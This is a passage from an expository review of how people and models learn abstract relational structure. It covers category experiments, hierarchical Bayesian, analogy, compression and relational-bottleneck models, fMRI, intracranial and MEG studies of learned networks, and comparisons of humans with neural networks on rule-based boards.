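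The difference was greatest when the instructions named the four relations and warned that no single property would always work. With that help, 95% of the people judging who was winning learned the task, but only 50% of those sorting into A and B did. The advice seems to have hurt the second group. They answered faster than any other group and more often mentioned features such as "dark" or "large" when describing their strategies. Jung and Hummel suspect that they stopped looking at relations.

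Jung and Hummel explain these results by supposing that people learn a relational category by comparing its members and keeping what they all have in common. None of the four relations holds in every picture in category A, so this process leaves nothing. But the circle is ahead on three of the four in every picture, and the question about winning encourages people to notice this. "Winning" is a relation between relations, and it holds for every picture in the category.

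Part of the benefit came from having to compare the shapes. In a second experiment, people needed 699 trials on average when sorting the shapes into categories, 492 when deciding which shape was "daxier" (a made-up word), and 330 when judging who was winning. The idea of a contest may help further, since it suggests counting points. In *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, Jung and Hummel (2015) also conclude that comparison helps people learn categories of this kind.

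### Learning without a question to answer

Participants in statistical learning experiments are not asked to find anything. In relational matching tasks, participants must decide which card goes with which, and in the adult experiments they are also told whether each answer was right. An adult who passes a matching task can compare relations when asked to, but might never do so while watching a stream of pictures.

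Someone who fails a matching test may still be able to learn a relation from exposure. *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* (Richland and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the ability to reason about relations from the likelihood of doing so. Kroupin and Carey's results suggest that some four-year-olds have the ability but look for something else. People who watch a stream get even less guidance about what to look for, so what they usually notice may matter more.

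The people who studied the cells without mapping them were doing something closer to learning from exposure. Their failure suggests that seeing many examples may not reveal a complicated relation between relations. But they were trying to find a rule, and Doumas and Hummel measured only their choices and what they could report. Response times might have revealed some implicit knowledge. The relation was also difficult. Szabó and Fiser found that some people who simply watched scenes learned that the two shapes in a pair always differed in colour.

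Infants provide the most direct evidence of learning a relation from exposure. Shivaram and colleagues describe experiments in which infants as young as three months saw several pairs of identical items, or several pairs of different items, and then looked longer at new pairs that broke the pattern. They did this without instructions or rewards. But they needed pairs that were easy to line up, many repetitions and a short delay before the test, and there is no evidence that they remembered the relation afterwards.

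These infants also had to recognise only one relation. Hochmann, Mody and Carey have proposed that they could do so by comparing each new pair with one remembered pair, such as two matching cups. That would be a clumsy way to pass relational match-to-sample, because a child would have to keep the sample, the choices and the remembered cups in mind at once.

An experimenter could test whether exposure can teach a link between relations by showing adults a stream of picture pairs, each with two identical or two different pictures, and using new pictures every time. For one group, the type of pair would usually stay the same from one pair to the next. For a second group, it would usually alternate. If the first group became faster when the type stayed the same and the second when it changed, neither familiar pictures nor a general tendency to expect more of the same could explain the difference.

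## Models that learn the abstract regularity itself

Models of network learning cannot represent a fact such as "pairs are horizontal", which applies to new shapes as well as old ones. Researchers have built four kinds of model that can learn such facts. The first kind estimates how much categories vary, the second compares examples and keeps what they share, the third searches for the shortest description of a sequence, and the fourth is a neural network that passes on only comparisons between items.

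### Bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced overhypotheses in 1955 with an example about marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw a single black marble from a new bag. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest, but because every earlier bag held a single colour, they can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black.

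Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned this reasoning into a model that infers facts at several levels of generality at once. The lower level describes each bag by its share of black marbles. The upper level describes the whole stack by m, the average share of black marbles across the bags, and α, which measures how mixed the bags are. When α is small, almost every bag is nearly all one colour, whereas a large α means that every bag has roughly the same mix as the whole stack. The model starts with only weak expectations about m and α and updates its estimates at both levels with each new marble.

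Mathematically, the bags' shares of black follow a beta distribution with parameters αm and α(1 − m). Suppose someone who knows m and α has drawn n marbles from a new bag, k of them black. The chance that the next one is black is

(αm + k) / (α + n)

The stack's average therefore counts as much as α marbles from the new bag. After one black marble, the formula becomes (αm + 1)/(α + 1). The table shows the results when half of all marbles are black (m = 0.5).

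| Earlier bags | After 1 black marble | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mixed (α = 10) | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The learner also has to work out α. If m is 0.5, two marbles from the same bag match with probability 0.95 when α is 0.1 (mostly uniform bags) and 0.55 when α is 10 (mixed bags). Each bag that yields a matching pair therefore multiplies the odds of uniform over mixed bags by 1.75, and ten such bags multiply them by about 270. The learner can become sure about the stack after seeing only two marbles from each bag.

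In simulations by Kemp and colleagues, a model given 64 draws from single-coloured bags became most confident that bags are uniform when the draws were two marbles from each of 32 bags. Those 32 matching pairs raise the odds of α = 0.1 over α = 1, the mean of the model's prior, by a factor of about 2,200. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags, one all black and one all white, raises the odds by a factor of only about 17. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags provides no evidence about α, because a single marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match.

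### Tribes, shapes and substances

In 1983 Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an island tribe, the Barratos, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 members of each of 20 invented tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. After one member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe shared his skin colour, but it predicted that most of the tribe was obese only after many more obese members. A version that could not adjust α and m predicted 75% for both traits. Because Kemp and colleagues chose the 20 tribes, the result shows how someone with that experience should reason, but not what experience people had relied on.

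The model also learns that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Smith and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-olds names for four invented categories over eight weeks. Each category had only two objects, which matched in shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The children then saw an object from a new category and had to choose another of the same kind. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, although two other objects matched it in texture or colour. Given the same objects, the model also picked the shape match. Two objects per category was also the best number in the marble simulations.

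The model can handle new shapes only if it can recognise them as shapes, so Kemp and colleagues allowed for ten shapes, although the training objects had only four. When Smith and colleagues showed children the same objects without naming them, the children did not extend the pattern to new categories. The model predicts that they would have, as long as they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, but also say that the model may need to give names a special role.

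An extended version of the model sorts categories into broader kinds without the number of kinds being set in advance. After training on two categories of solid objects and two of non-solid substances, it learned to match new solids by shape and new non-solids by material. But nothing in the model makes shape easier to learn about than material. When Samuelson (2002) tried to teach one group of children to attend to shape and another to attend to material, only the shape group learned.

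Other learners can miss the regularity even when it is present in the data. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that the hierarchical model recovered it from invented sentences, but small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, learned nothing about new nouns from the same sentences.

### The rule before the examples

Hierarchical models can learn a general pattern before they learn much about particular cases. In one simulation, Kemp and colleagues drew two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. The model gave a fairly high probability to most bags in the stack being mixed, but its estimates of the contents of any particular bag remained uncertain.

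Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) call this effect the "blessing of abstraction" in *Learning a Theory of Causality*. They simulated 50 systems of four variables each. One variable in each system was an intervention, meaning that its value was set from outside the system, as when an experimenter flips a switch. The learner had to work out what caused what in each system, and also the general laws that all the systems followed, such as that nothing within a system affects an intervention. There were 543 possible causal structures for each system and 691 possible sets of laws.

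The learner usually found the right laws from fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the individual systems. By about 60 observations, it identified the structures as well as a learner that had known the laws from the start. Spreading the same number of observations over more systems helped, just as spreading draws over more bags did. The learner was extremely slow without a visible feature marking which variables were interventions, but it still learned fast when features marked only some of them.

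These are simulations of ideal learners. People do not always learn the general pattern first, and Samuel Gershman explains why even an ideal learner may not. Learning the general pattern draws on evidence from many cases, which speeds it up, but each observation is more informative about its own case than about the pattern. If the cases differ widely, combining them helps little. In his experiment, people learned the abstract knowledge quickly or slowly depending on how widely the cases varied.

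Experiments on learning from exposure fit the model less well. Participants in Emberson and Rubinstein's study learned links between particular animals but not the equally reliable links between kinds of animal. Garber and Fiser's implicit learners are harder to explain. The model predicts that they should immediately find new pairs in the old orientation easier to learn, but they did so only after sleep. The hierarchical model has no mechanism for interference between memories or for change during sleep, so it would need additional parts to explain this result.

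### Choosing among hypotheses that are already there

A common objection is that these models only choose among answers that their designers have supplied. The marble model, for example, has a built-in parameter, α, that lets stacks differ in how mixed their bags are, and learning only adjusts its value. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that a learner must already be able to represent a hypothesis in order to test it, so nobody can acquire a completely new concept by testing hypotheses.

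Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies that a learner can have a hypothesis in two ways, and illustrates them with a typewriter. An English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The documents it could produce are like a learner's latent hypothesis space, and those that someone has typed are like the explicit one. Learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one, where the learner can test and compare them. It cannot add anything to the latent space, because any rule for adding hypotheses would define a larger latent space. Perfors therefore considers Fodor's argument true of every learner, including people, but trivial.

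This reply works against Fodor, but the amount of built-in knowledge still matters. A typewriter can produce an enormous range of documents, while the marble model can do little more than raise or lower α. Kemp and colleagues accept that some knowledge must come first and hope to make the starting assumptions simple enough that nobody will object. Their assumptions about α and m are simple, but the model is also given the facts that marbles come in bags, which bag each marble came from, and that colour is a feature to track. Someone watching shapes in a grid has to discover which shapes belong together before they have anything like bags.

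### Lining up examples

Another theory holds that people gain abstract knowledge by comparing examples. In structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983, people match the parts of two situations by the roles they play. Suppose one picture shows a dog chasing a cat and another shows a cat chasing a mouse. The two cats look alike, but the cat in the first picture has the same role as the mouse in the second because both are being chased. After matching them by role, a learner can discard the particular animals and keep what the pictures share, which is that one animal chases another. Gentner and Hoyos (2017), in *Analogy and Abstraction*, connect this kind of comparison to human development.

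Structure mapping needs learners who already think of "chases" as a relation with two roles. DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), which Doumas and Hummel tested with their drawings of cells, is a model of how people could acquire such relations. *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) combines DORA with an earlier model of analogy.

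DORA starts with objects described by unstructured lists of features. Suppose it first encounters a pan next to a spoon and later a dog next to a mouse. It learns the relation "larger than" in four steps:

1. It compares the two objects in each scene. The model assumes that a larger object produces more neural activity, so when the two compete, the larger one becomes active first. The order is the same for any pair of unequal objects, so the model can learn to treat it as a sign of "more" and "less".
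2. It compares the pan with the dog. Both contribute activity to any feature they share, which makes those features about twice as active as the others. These include "more" in size but might also include an accident, such as being dark.
3. It stores the most active features as a unit of its own. Further comparisons with objects that are not dark remove the accident and leave a unit that represents the larger thing in any pair. The model learns a unit for the smaller thing in the same way.
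4. Because the two units keep occurring together, it links them as the two roles of a single relation.

The model must also keep track of which object has which role. If a player in a video game knows only that something is to the left of something else, they can't tell which way to move. DORA represents these roles through timing. The units for "left" and the paddle fire close together, and the units for "right" and the ball fire close together at another moment. If the ball moves to the other side, the same units fire in new combinations, so the model doesn't need a separate unit for "paddle on the left" or for every position on the screen.

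Doumas and colleagues tested this with Breakout, in which a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball towards bricks. The model learned relations from simple images, then used reinforcement learning to learn which ones mattered in the game. A useful rule might be to move right when the paddle is to the left of the ball. The model could then play Pong on its first attempt by analogy with Breakout. The paddle in Pong is at the side and moves up and down, so the model had to replace "left of" and "right" with "below" and "up". It also learned relations in an order that resembles children's development.

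An older criticism of DORA was that its designers supplied the features on which relations depend, which is most of what a learner has to discover. The first step above addresses that criticism, because the model now learns to detect "same", "more" and "less" from simple images. But it still receives a scene as a set of separate objects, each with its own size and position, and its methods of comparison and timing are built in. It is also harder to see how "chases" or "causes" could come from comparing amounts of activity than how "larger than" could.

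If comparison drives learning, people should do best when they can hold two examples in mind and line them up. Doumas and Hummel's results fit this prediction, since only people who mapped one drawing correctly onto another could state the rule. Comparison is less successful when nothing is common to every member of a category, as Jung and Hummel found with their circles and squares. Someone who has seen only one example has nothing to compare it with. *Abstraction and Relational learning* uses this situation to argue for a hierarchical model of relational categories, which learns a general description of what members of a category have in common. Its first experiment suggests that the model can also explain some of the results taken as evidence for comparison. A defender of comparison could answer that people compare a single example with others they remember, but it would then be hard to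 find a case without comparison.

### The shortest description

If a sequence contains a pattern, a description that uses the pattern is shorter than a full list of its items. Compression models treat learning as a search for such descriptions. This is closely related to Bayesian inference, in which a description that is one bit shorter corresponds to a hypothesis that has twice the prior probability.

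Shuchen Wu's doctoral thesis, *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* (2025), develops a model that starts with chunks, which are runs of items that often occur together. Suppose a stream often contains "cup, key, star, shoe", and also versions with a moon, ring, cross, leaf or bell in place of the star. The model first learns that "cup, key" is a chunk. It then finds that all six pictures appear between "cup, key" and "shoe", and replaces them with a variable, X. Writing out all six versions takes 24 symbols, while storing "cup, key, X, shoe" and the six pictures that X can be takes ten. The model can then use the new pattern as part of a longer chunk, which may contain other variables. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (2025) also covers this combination of chunking and abstraction.

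Wu's experiments with people support parts of this account. In a reaction-time task, people adapted to the chunks in a sequence and traded accuracy against speed. In a memory task, they used abstract patterns to remember sequences more efficiently and carried the patterns over to new sequences. But it is less clear that people form variables from exposure alone. In Yim and colleagues' study, passive listeners did not learn that items with the same partners were alike, which the model has to learn in order to create X.

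In this example, X is only a list of the pictures that have appeared in one position, so it cannot express a rule such as ABA, which requires two positions to match.

Wu's model and the hierarchical Bayesian model also predict different orders of learning. Wu's model has to find chunks before it can detect that some of them are interchangeable. The hierarchical model can learn the general pattern first if it gets a little data from each of many different cases. Szabó and Fiser found that only people who knew the pairs well learned the colour rule, but this does not decide between the models, because those people saw a few pairs many times. A better test would show people many different pairs only two or three times each, then measure whether they had learned what the pairs have in common without learning the pairs themselves.

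*A Computational Cognitive Model for Processing Repetitions of Hierarchical Relations* (Ren, Guan and Rohrmeier, 2025) describes a model that compresses relations instead of items. In the paper's example, making coffee involves preparing the ground coffee and preparing the water. These tasks share no actions or ingredients, but they can have the same structure, such as fetching something and then processing it. The model represents the activity as a small program made of relations and can mark one part of the program as a repeat of another.

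The model scores a program by its size. A single relation has a size of one. The size of a combination is the size of the relation that joins the parts, plus one for a symbol that shows which parts repeat, plus the sizes of the parts that are not repeats. Suppose each half of the coffee task has a size of three. Describing the halves separately gives a total of 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8. Describing them as having the same structure gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so the model chooses that program. It then represents a relation between relations, because the program specifies that the parts of both halves fit together in the same way.

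The main difficulty is finding the shortest program, because even a short sequence can be the output of an enormous number of programs. Webb, Frankland and colleagues argue in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) that standard search methods often cannot find programs as rich as human concepts. Ren and colleagues narrow the search by limiting each relation to two parts, which is just enough for the model to find both side-by-side and nested repeats. Within that limit, their method is guaranteed to find the shortest program. Goodman and colleagues checked every possible set of laws in their simulations, but they point to methods that sample hypotheses instead. Other researchers use neural networks to identify promising programs.

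These shortcuts make the search possible, but they depend on the designers choosing the right building blocks. Ren and colleagues wrote the relations for coffee-making by hand and took the relations for a chord sequence from a simplified grammar of jazz harmony. They demonstrated the model on these two short examples as a proof of concept and did not test whether people find the same structure. Overlan and colleagues tested their program-based model on people, but the participants were looking for a rule.

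### Passing on only the comparisons

Webb and colleagues propose using a relational bottleneck to learn abstract patterns without searching through programs. A relational bottleneck is any part of a system that passes on relations between items but blocks information about the items themselves, so the rest of the network can learn only about relations.

A network usually compares two items with an inner product. It turns each item into a list of numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds the results. If "ga" becomes (0.6, 0.8) and "ti" becomes (0.8, −0.6), comparing "ga" with itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and comparing it with "ti" gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The table shows what passes through the bottleneck for three sequences.

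| Sequence | First and second | First and third | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ga ti ga | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wo fe wo | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ga ti ti | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rest of the network receives the same input for "ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo", so if it learns to recognise one, it will recognise the other, even if it has never encountered "wo" or "fe". Comparing the results of these comparisons would extend this to relational match-to-sample. Two apples give 1, two cups give 1, and a cup and a shoe give 0, so the two cups match the two apples.

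Real networks have to learn how to turn items into numbers, so comparing two items rarely gives exactly 0 or 1. "Ga" and "ka" might score 0.9, and the network could treat them as the same syllable. Relations such as "larger than" depend on order, so to represent them the network can convert the first and second items differently before comparing them.

Webb and colleagues describe the idea more formally with information theory. A system receives an input X, compresses it into Z, and uses Z to predict a target Y. A good Z keeps little information about X but a lot about Y, so the system tries to make

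I(X; Z) − w · I(Z; Y)

as small as possible. Here I measures how much information two variables share, and w sets how much accurate prediction matters compared with compression. It is usually difficult to find the best Z. But if relations between items are enough to predict Y, the designer can restrict Z to relations. The system then has far fewer possibilities to consider, and one of them is sure to be good enough.

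Several networks work this way. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has one pathway that processes what items look like and another, the controller, that keeps track of their roles. When "ga" arrives, the network stores it in memory alongside the controller's current state, which acts as a label for the first position. "Ti" matches nothing in memory, so it gets a new label. When "ga" returns, it matches the first entry, so the network sends that entry's label to the controller. The controller therefore receives a signal that the third item matches the first, but no information about "ga" itself. DORA also separates roles from the objects that fill them, but the ESBN learns its labels through training. The Compositional Relation Network passes on a table of all the pairwise comparisons between items. The Abstractor uses such a table to direct a version of the attention mechanism in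 transformers.

The ESBN can learn relational patterns from as few as four examples. Webb and colleagues compare this with young children, who typically need fewer than 20, while standard networks need thousands. Similar networks that had a memory but did not separate the pathways needed about ten times as much training. When the researchers trained several networks on five of 100 objects and tested them on the other 95, only the ESBN generalised well, although most of the others did well when training had included all the objects.

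However, the designers decided in advance that relations were what mattered, which is much of what a person in an experiment has to discover. Webb and colleagues reply that they build in no particular rule or symbol. The network still has to learn which features to compare and what to do with the results, and inner products are flexible enough to represent any kind of relation. In the version published in 2024, they also note that genetically determined features of the brain can act as this kind of built-in bias, and suggest that human cognition may have adapted to tasks that depend on relations.

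A strict bottleneck would make it hard for people to attend to anything except relations, but Kroupin and Carey's four-year-olds seemed to have the opposite difficulty. A more plausible model would have one route for features, another for relations, and some way to choose between them. The networks also learn from an error signal that measures how far each answer is from the correct one, while people in statistical learning experiments get no feedback. Predicting the next item in a stream could provide such a signal, but a network that passes on only comparisons could predict that the third syllable will repeat the first without being able to identify that syllable. To identify it, the network would have to retrieve it through a route that bypasses the bottleneck.

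## Brain recordings during structure learning

Response times alone often cannot show whether someone has learned only which items tend to follow which, or also a layout that would apply to any items. Brain recordings can help because they show which items evoke similar activity. If items from two different networks evoke similar activity and share nothing but their position, the brain must hold some information about position that does not depend on the item.

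### Two ways to measure similarity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Barron, Garvert and Behrens (2016), in *Repetition suppression*, point out that a typical voxel contains more than 100,000 neurons. If some of them respond to a picture of a cat and others to a picture of a pan, the voxel's average response could still be the same for both.

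Repetition suppression gets around this problem. Neurons respond less when something they are sensitive to soon appears again, so a cat evokes a weaker response after another cat than after a pan. If the response to a cat after a dog falls in between, some neurons respond to both cats and dogs. To study a network, researchers check whether the response to each item grows with its distance in the network from the previous item.

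Scientists still debate what causes repetition suppression. Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, compared several explanations. The only one that fitted all their data was that each neuron's response shrinks by an amount that depends on how close the repeated stimulus is to the one the neuron prefers. A region can also inherit suppression from another region that feeds into it, so suppression does not always appear where the similarity arises.

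Representational similarity analysis compares patterns across many voxels. The table gives invented responses of four voxels to three pictures.

| Picture | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Pan | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The averages are identical, but the cat's pattern has a correlation of 0.9 with the dog's and −0.9 with the pan's. Researchers calculate this correlation for every pair of items and check whether items that are close in the network have similar patterns. The method works best where neighbouring voxels contain different mixtures of neurons, and they differ less in the prefrontal cortex than in visual areas.

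### One network, one session

Stiso, Lynn and colleagues (2022), in *Neurophysiological Evidence for Cognitive Map Formation during Sequence Learning*, recorded from electrodes implanted inside the skulls of people with epilepsy. Thirteen patients did 1,000 trials of a key-pressing task with ten keys, and 11 had usable recordings. The order of the keys came from either a network with two communities of five keys or a ring-shaped lattice. The researchers fitted the maximum entropy model to each patient's response times to estimate the network as that patient had learned it, blurred by memory errors. They then looked for electrode contacts where the similarities between neural responses to the ten keys matched this estimate.

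A contact counted as a match if it fitted the estimate better than at least 95 of 100 versions with the trial order shuffled, and better than it fitted the true network. By chance alone, nearly 5% of contacts would match, and 46 contacts, or 5.0%, did. The total is therefore no evidence that the brain represents the learned network. Stiso and colleagues focus on regions with higher rates, such as the amygdala, but the amygdala's rate is based on three matches among 11 contacts.

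In patients who had seen the network with communities, activity at the matching contacts separated the two communities almost perfectly, but the researchers had chosen these contacts because their activity resembled an estimate that usually contains the communities. Within the first 500 trials, activity at these contacts also matched the estimated network better than it matched the positions of the keys (p = 0.004). This suggests fast learning, but the researchers had used those same trials to help select the contacts. The patients did not respond reliably more slowly at the border between communities, although 47 people who did the task online did.

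Recordings from single neurons are more direct. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports recordings of 1,456 neurons from people who saw pictures drawn from a pyramid-shaped network. The hippocampus and entorhinal cortex are neighbouring regions deep in the temporal lobe that support memory and navigation. Before learning began, about half of the neurons in these regions already responded more strongly to one picture than to the others, so the researchers could compare each neuron's responses to pictures directly linked to that one with its responses to the rest.

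Kahn, Szymula and colleagues (2025), in *Network structure influences the strength of learned neural representations*, found that some network structures lead to stronger neural representations than others. This fits with Lynn and colleagues' finding that people responded faster on the modular graph than on the lattice. The 2025 result does not favour a particular model of learning, because memory errors and long-range forecasts would both produce such differences.

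### The same layout with the objects rearranged

In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of a network's layout that is independent of the objects in it. They taught 23 people two networks with the same layout and the same 17 objects, but with the objects in different positions. A blue or red background showed which network applied.

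A smaller example shows how the test works. Suppose each network is a line of five pictures:

- Blue: cat, dog, cup, jug, pan
- Red: cup, cat, pan, dog, jug

The screen shows the dog on red and then the cat on blue. The dog and cat are one step apart in the blue network and two steps apart in the red one. But the dog is in the fourth position on red and the cat is in the first position on blue, so their positions are three steps apart. If a region stores only the blue links or only the red links, its response to the cat should reflect a distance of one or two, respectively. If it stores positions regardless of what occupies them, the response should reflect a distance of three. Someone could match two lines end to end in either direction, but the real layout had no symmetry, so there was only one way to match its positions across the two networks.

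Participants learned one network on the first day, the other on the second, and practised both on the third. They memorised pairs of objects, watched random walks and navigated from one object to another, usually with feedback and small payments, but nobody told them that the pairs formed a network. The first scan was on the fourth day, and 22 people returned for a second scan one to seven days later. In the scanner they watched objects while the background switched between colours, and occasionally judged which of two objects was fewer steps away from the last object shown.

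Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the midline, varied with the distance between positions across the two networks (p = 0.003 after correction for searching the whole brain). This effect emerged in the second scan and differed significantly between the scans (p = 0.02, d = 0.55). Representational similarity in the same region also increased between scans (p = 0.005).

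The second analysis is only partly a check on the first, because it used the same scans and looked only at voxels where suppression had already grown between sessions, although its patterns came from different comparisons. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small. They attribute the change to consolidation, the gradual reorganisation of memories after learning. But by the second scan people had also practised switching between the networks for another 544 trials, and they made better judgements than in the first. Scanning another group twice on the same day could have shown whether practice was enough to produce the change.

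The left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, seemed to store the specific networks. In the first scan, its responses tracked distances in both the network in use and the other one. The similarity analysis supported this less clearly, and its result was no longer significant after excluding comparisons of each object with itself (p = 0.072).

### Networks of different sizes

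Both methods require matching the positions in the two networks one to one, which is impossible if one network has 36 pictures and the other has 42. In *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026) instead examined which voxels' activity rises and falls together. This approach doesn't require matching pictures. If the brain uses the same code for both networks, the combinations of voxels that account for most of the variation in activity on one network should also account for much of it on the other.

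Researchers trained 28 people for four days on two grid-like networks and two networks with communities. The networks in each pair differed in size and used different pictures. In the entorhinal cortex, activity patterns found on grid-like networks explained activity on grid-like networks better than patterns found on networks with communities did. This agrees with recordings from rodents, in which the entorhinal cortex uses the same code for different physical spaces.

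The scans showed no clear sign of a shared code for communities. The method may have missed one, because it also found little consistency when people saw the same community network in different parts of the scan. By the end of training, 26 of the 28 participants had noticed that the pictures in two of the sets formed groups, so people can evidently know about communities even when a scan gives no clear sign of it.

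### Reusing parts on the same day

Another experiment found signs of reuse within a single session. Researchers recorded 51 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, as they watched sequences of composite pictures, such as a cat on a chair. The two parts of the pictures changed according to separate patterns.

In the first phase, one group saw pictures in which one part cycled through four images while the other moved back and forth along a line of six. A second group saw one part move along a line of four while the other followed a "bridge", two loops of three images joined by a link. Both groups then watched new pictures that combined the cycle of four with the bridge of six. Each group had seen only one of these two patterns before.

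After each sequence, participants chose which picture would follow a given one. The first group was better at predicting the cycle and the second group was better at predicting the bridge, a difference that general practice cannot explain. On questions about transitions between composite pictures that they had never seen, the first group was still better on the cycle, but the second group was not reliably better on the bridge.

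Participants also looked at the images one at a time before and after the task. Images from the two phases came to evoke more similar activity if they had followed the same pattern, from about 300 to 680 milliseconds after an image appeared. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts brain activity into categories, to recognise three kinds of step: away from the bridge, to or from its ends, and across it. On the new images, it recognised these steps better in people who had previously learned the bridge than in those who had learned the line.

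Among the 25 people who had learned the bridge, those whose steps the classifier recognised more easily also predicted familiar steps better (a rank correlation of 0.41, p = 0.041). There was no such link for unseen transitions. The researchers say the groups were too small for firm conclusions about individual differences.

### Minutes, nights and days

The timing differs across these results. The MEG participants reused a pattern after a five-minute break, whereas the shared code in the prefrontal cortex appeared days after training. In Garber and Fiser's *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, people who were unaware of the pairs transferred the pairs' orientation to new shapes only after a night's sleep.

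Awareness might explain part of the difference. The MEG participants had to predict the next picture after every sequence, which gave them a reason to look for patterns, and Garber and Fiser's explicit learners also seemed to transfer the orientation at once. But deliberate learning does not always lead to immediate transfer. In *Memory reactivation during sleep promotes structure abstraction*, Solomon, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) taught people about imaginary animals, with feedback on every answer. A network, with or without communities, determined which features occurred together. People who had just learned an animal with communities did no better on a second one, with entirely new features, than people who had first learned an animal without them.

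In a further experiment, 92 people had a three-hour break between learning phases. Some stayed awake, and others napped while the researchers quietly played sounds they had heard while learning one of the earlier animals, to try to reactivate the memory. Only people who heard the sounds for the animal with communities did better than the baseline group, who had stayed awake and had learned only animals without communities. People who heard more of these sounds during deep sleep tended to score higher.

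The evidence that participants had transferred the layout is fairly weak. The group that heard the matching sounds had its clearest advantage in picking out three core features that every animal of a kind shared (77% against about 60% in the other groups). Both types of network had such features, so someone could do well on this test without knowing about communities. When arranging features by how they went together, the same group only narrowly beat the baseline (p = 0.046). An overall comparison of the four groups was not significant on either test.

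One night of sleep also doesn't seem to be enough for the prefrontal code to appear. Baram and colleagues didn't detect it in their first scan, although participants had by then slept three times since starting the first network and twice since starting the second. But the layout had 17 positions, and may take longer to separate from its objects than a fact such as "pairs are horizontal". The code could also have been present in the first scan but too weak to detect with 22 people.

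### Having a code and using it

A shared code is hard to explain if people store only tables of links between items, such as the successor representation's forecasts, because these tables do not match positions across networks. But several other models predict the code equally well, because they all give objects in matching positions similar representations. A hierarchical model could store one layout and treat each network as an example of it. A learner that compares examples could match the networks position by position. A neural network with a relational bottleneck could discard the objects and keep only how they relate.

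A simpler code might also produce part of the result. Some objects had more links than others, and objects in matching positions always had the same number. A region that responded only to the number of links would therefore respond similarly to matching positions without representing the layout.

Finding a code in the brain does not show that people use it. In Baram and colleagues' data, the medial temporal lobe carried information about the network that did not currently apply, but that network's effect on people's choices was only about a tenth as large as that of the network in use (0.07 against 0.75 in the fitted model). The task in the scanner did not require the prefrontal code either, because participants could answer every question from the particular network on the screen.

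Baram and colleagues suggest teaching people a third network with the same layout after the second scan. If people with a stronger prefrontal code learned it faster, but did not learn a network with a different layout faster, the code would be a better candidate for what people transfer. Even then, something else, such as good memory, could strengthen both the code and the transfer. Changing the code and seeing whether transfer changes with it would give stronger evidence. Solomon and colleagues intervened by playing sounds during sleep, but they targeted memories in general rather than the code, and they did not measure whether a shared code had formed.

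## Neural networks trained on the same tasks as people

Researchers can remove a code from an artificial neural network and test whether the network can still transfer, which they cannot do with a human brain. They also control the network's training, so comparing it with people on the same task can show how much people already bring to the task.

Two comparisons from 2023 suggested that people find the rule behind a set of examples, while neural networks learn the statistical patterns that go with it. Later experiments found that networks can learn such rules too, but whether they do depends heavily on how researchers train them.

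### Boards with and without a rule

In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2023), Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues had people and networks play a game on a seven-by-seven grid of tiles. Each tile hides either red or blue, and one red tile is uncovered at the start. The player tries to uncover every red tile while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles follow one of eight rules, such as forming a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern, or a shape and its copy. A player who works out the rule can tell where many of the remaining red tiles must be.

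But someone could also do fairly well just by learning that red tiles tend to have red neighbours. To separate knowledge of the rules from knowledge of such patterns, the researchers made a matching set of boards for each rule. They trained a small network to guess the colour of any tile from the other 48. Then they started with a random board and used the network to choose a new colour for one tile at a time, going over the whole board 20 times. The resulting boards, called metamers, had nearly the same statistics as the originals, such as how often neighbouring tiles matched, but were not produced by a rule.

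People played after a short explanation, with no training. The networks were meta-learners, trained on many related tasks to learn new ones faster. Each board was a task, and each network trained on two million games with boards of one kind. People did better on boards with a rule than on metamers, while the networks did better on metamers (p < 0.001 for both). People also beat the networks on seven of the eight kinds of rule-based board but lost to them on seven of the eight kinds of metamer.

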